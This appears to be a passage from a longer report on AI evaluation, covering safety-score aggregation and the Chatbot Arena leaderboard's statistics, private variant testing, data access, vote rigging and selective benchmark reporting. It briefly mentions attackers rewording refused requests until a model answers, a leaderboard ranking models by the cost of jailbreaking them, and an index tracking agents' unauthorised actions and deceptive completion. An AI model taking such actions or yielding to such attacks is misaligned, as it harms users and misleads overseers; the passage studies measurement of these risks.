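The firm tracks models' capabilities over time with a separate Progress Index, which uses one continuous scale. The Safety Index will need something similar once it adds new harms and more sophisticated attacks. The simplest option is to run the old and new versions on the same models for a while and publish both sets of scores.

### Averages and rare failures

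In the example at the start, model A refused 99% of harmful requests and model B refused 90%. In an average, this is a nine-point difference on one component, but B answers ten times as many harmful requests as A. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one answer from A and about a 65% chance from B. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may always refuse one request and always answer another. But an attacker can keep rewording a request and needs only one useful answer.

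FAR.AI, a research organisation, scores models in a way that reflects this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that it ranks them by how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A model doesn't rank higher for refusing many clumsy requests if one cheap method works every time. The ranking depends on the testers' skill, because a model may look expensive to break only until someone finds a better method. The cost of an attack also doesn't show whether the model is useful for anything else.

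Another option is to rate a model by its worst type of harm, but chance affects a minimum more than an average. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 95% for each of four types of harm, and the test has 125 prompts per type. The lowest of the four measured rates will average about 93% by chance alone. It would be lower still with fewer prompts or more types of harm, so minimums from different tests are hard to compare.

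In some of its capability tests, Artificial Analysis already gives a task no credit if the model fails in certain ways. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, one test of office software does this when the model breaks a safety rule along the way. A coding test gives zero to a change that fails any essential check, however good the rest is. The same rule would work for an agent safety test, where finishing the job shouldn't make up for deleting a customer's data.

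No scoring rule can make up for having too few prompts when failures are rare. If a model refuses all of 500 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 requests without a failure, and those requests would have to resemble what real attackers try. For the most dangerous requests, skilled people searching for weaknesses are therefore likely to reveal more than a longer list of standard prompts would.

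A compiler could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum refusal rate for each severe harm, then using average scores to rank only the models that meet every minimum. With a minimum of 95%, model B would fail however heavily refusals were weighted, and model A would pass even though it refuses two in five harmless questions. The choice of minimum would be as debatable as any weight, and a 95% minimum would separate a model at 94.9% from one at 95.1% even though the difference could easily be due to chance. But readers could see from the minimum how much failure the compiler accepts, which they can't see from a weight of 70% or 80%.

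## Chatbot Arena: selective submission and unequal access

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by users' preferences, not by safety. Its history is still useful for judging safety scores because researchers have documented how companies can game the ranking, and its operators have responded publicly. Arena now tracks some safety-related behaviour separately. According to its *Product Changelog*, it launched an Alignment Index for AI agents on October 8, 2026, which covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion".

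### From votes to ratings

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors that meet in pairs. Each AI model $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$, and the probability that voters prefer it to model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Suppose voters prefer A to B in 75 votes out of 100, and B to C in 60 out of 90. The odds are then 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, and strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit them exactly. The method predicts that A would beat C in six votes out of seven, even though no voter has compared the two. Real votes don't fit this neatly, so Arena looks for the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

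The published rating is $400 \log_{10} \pi_i$ plus a constant. A would be 191 points above B, and B 120 points above C.

The gaps at the top of the real table are much smaller. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points (±5, from 27,189 votes) and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 (±4, from 72,099 votes), according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A two-point lead means voters would prefer the first model 50.3% of the time. The model in 22nd place had 1480 points, and voters would still prefer it to the leader 46% of the time. Because the scores are so close, a few undeserved points can move a model up many places.

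Arena shows this uncertainty by publishing a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst ranks that the models' confidence intervals allow. But like the Leiden Ranking's stability intervals, the rank spread covers only some kinds of error. It doesn't show how many attempts a developer had.

### The best of 27 private tests

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under made-up names. They can therefore enter several variants of a model, see the ratings privately and release only the best one.

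*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice using records of two million battles, as Arena calls its comparisons, between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles in early 2025 and examined the unnamed models' responses about who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. The paper discloses that several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena and began the study after noticing that one of them appeared in few battles.

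Testing many variants raises the best score even if the variants are identical. Suppose every variant's true rating is 1200, and each test gives either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. The score from one test averages 1200. The higher of two scores is 1210 three times out of four, so it averages 1205, and the highest of five averages about 1209.

On Arena the size of this effect depends on the number of votes. If a model faces opponents of about its own strength, the standard error of its rating is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points for $n$ votes. The best of several identical variants would then exceed the true rating by about this much on average:

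| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Thirteen points was also the gap between first and eighth place in September 2026.

The operators, then called LMArena, disputed how much this matters. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the rough figure above, and pointed out that it shrinks as new votes come in. If a model starts with 3,000 votes that overrate it by 13 points and then collects 24,000 new ones, the excess falls to about 1.4 points. This is a good answer for anyone who reads the table months later, but it helps less on launch day, when the developer announces the model's rank.

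Singh and colleagues had given much larger figures from a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from twenty in their text. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because more variants can't produce a smaller gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, argues that the result depends entirely on how much the variants were assumed to differ, and that the simulation conflates picking a lucky variant with picking a better one.

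The experiments by Singh and colleagues probably contain an example of each case. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but developers exploit this noise when they test repeatedly. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The test that Leydesdorff and colleagues applied to universities gives a $z$ of about 2.2, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

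If two companies make equally good variants, and one tests 27 and picks the best while the other tests only one, the first will usually rank higher. LMArena sees nothing wrong with picking the best version, because it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That argument is reasonable for someone who just wants the model that voters like most.

LMArena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity for. It also says that it tested nine for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This comparison leaves out Meta and Google, the heaviest users. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old one didn't and that some developers may not have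 known they could.

The version that wins votes may also differ from the one that people can use. Willison (2025) quotes a statement by the operators that Meta's Llama 4 entry was customised "to optimize for human preference". The operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard.

### Who gets the users' data

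Arena battles also give developers training data. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt users send the model, but a company whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20% of the data from its battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share of the data from its share of battles. Proprietary models got 61.4%, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. The 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from which models are counted as open, since the paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%.

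Some of the inequality came from how often Arena chose to show each model. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

To measure what the data are worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with an AI judge comparing each reply to one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested them on general knowledge with MMLU:

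| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of 112%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the figure does not reliably measure the effect on Arena itself. LMArena is right that the exact number may not carry over. But ArenaHard rankings correlate closely with Arena's, and prompts on Arena recur. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. The data therefore probably gives some advantage on the live leaderboard, though the gain could be much smaller for a large model whose developer already has plenty of chat data.

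### Is this a Matthew effect?

Leading models appear in more battles, so their developers collect more prompts, and training on those prompts could help their next model lead. In this respect, unequal access to data resembles the Matthew effect in science.

However, the mechanism is different from the one behind the duplicate papers. Arena's voters can't see the models' names before they vote, so a famous name shouldn't win votes by itself. Extra battles make a model's rating more precise, but they don't add points to it the way extra citations add to a total.

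The Dutch grants are a closer comparison, because a grant also gives the winner resources. A model trained on Arena data may learn to write replies that voters like better, so its higher rating would accurately measure preference. But the rating would mislead someone who took it as a sign of general ability, since the MMLU scores in the experiment didn't rise.

Nobody has yet shown the whole loop, in which good models get a company more Arena data and that data helps its next models rank higher. Companies whose good models get them more data may also make good models next time simply because they have more money and better researchers. A direct test would train two copies of a model on different, randomly assigned amounts of Arena data and enter both on the live leaderboard.

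Arena has found one advantage that is more like prestige. Since March 2026, it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles partway through. In these battles, voters tended to favor models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Uncorrected, this would presumably have helped the companies whose models people already used most. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a term to its statistical model to remove the effect.

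### What had changed by late 2026

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena shares results for unreleased models only with the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
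| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Chances are "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

So Arena has adopted the last recommendation, but a developer can still test many variants and release the best. A developer can also withdraw an unreleased model during a test, whereas Arena won't stop testing a public one.

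Arena has instead tried to limit the damage. Since September 2025, if it first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. This policy covers more models than LMArena's original promise, which applied only to developers that had tested more than ten variants at once. But the promise specified 2,000 fresh votes, while the current policy requires only "enough". Developers that get a score before public release must also confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't.

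In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to common kinds of battle, so that frequently shown models don't dominate the calculation. This doesn't equalise developers' access to data, and it can't supply new votes for a retired model when users' requests change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four invented models, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one halfway through such a change altered the ranking of the others.

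One of the rules has become vaguer. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of an adjustment. The later version omits the example, so readers can no longer tell from it whether leading models get extra battles.

Arena also sells evaluations. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) reports that it reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after it began selling them. If developers on the leaderboard buy these evaluations, Arena has the same conflict of interest as QS. The leaderboard policy doesn't mention such a conflict.

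### Two votes out of 57,477

Even when developers are honest, a handful of votes can decide first place. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly.

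| Ranking | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Removing two Chatbot Arena votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In both votes, it had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect on the ranking because the method gives the stronger model a high chance of winning.

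This is a worst case. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the ranking, and the two leaders were nearly tied. The result is a good reason to ignore which model comes first when scores are nearly equal, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking is fragile. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also includes only six models, and its top two may just have been further apart.

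People can manipulate the ranking by adding votes. Huang and colleagues cite *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) as finding that a few hundred manipulated votes, among about 1.7 million, could significantly change the top ranks. Hiding the models' names is only a partial defence, because other researchers found that an attacker can often work out which model wrote a reply. Careless voting can also affect the ranking. In another study, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

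Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out voters with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name. These votes made up less than 4% of the total when Arena tightened this filter. Nobody has published a test of how well the current filters stop a determined attacker.

### Choosing which results to publicise

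A developer whose model does badly on Arena can advertise its results on another benchmark. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more for marketing than for scientific comparison.

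Choosing which benchmarks to report can make a model look better than it is, just as private testing can. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each will come out ahead on about ten by luck, and both developers can announce ten wins. The study covers only the benchmarks developers highlighted, not those they ran and left out, so it can't show how often this happens. Some benchmarks are rarely highlighted simply because they are new or cover a specialised skill. Requiring every developer to report results on the same set of tests would remove the doubt.

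Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*. All eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. One said a ranking helped to "limit my search space". All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed benchmarks, though five raised the possibility of vote manipulation. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model.

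The paradox is less general than the paper suggests. Five of the eight participants knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow their options. The sample is also small, and the researchers recruited it through one university's computer science department and personal contacts. The pressure to use rankings seems to vary by field. All three specialists in language processing said reviewers expect comparisons with the top models, while those who study privacy or how people use computers reported no such pressure.

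People choosing a model can reasonably use Arena to draw up a shortlist. The September 2026 table can help rule out models hundreds of points below the leaders, but it gives almost no reason to prefer the first model to the tenth. Price might be a reason to choose one over the other, and seven of the eight researchers wanted leaderboards to show it.
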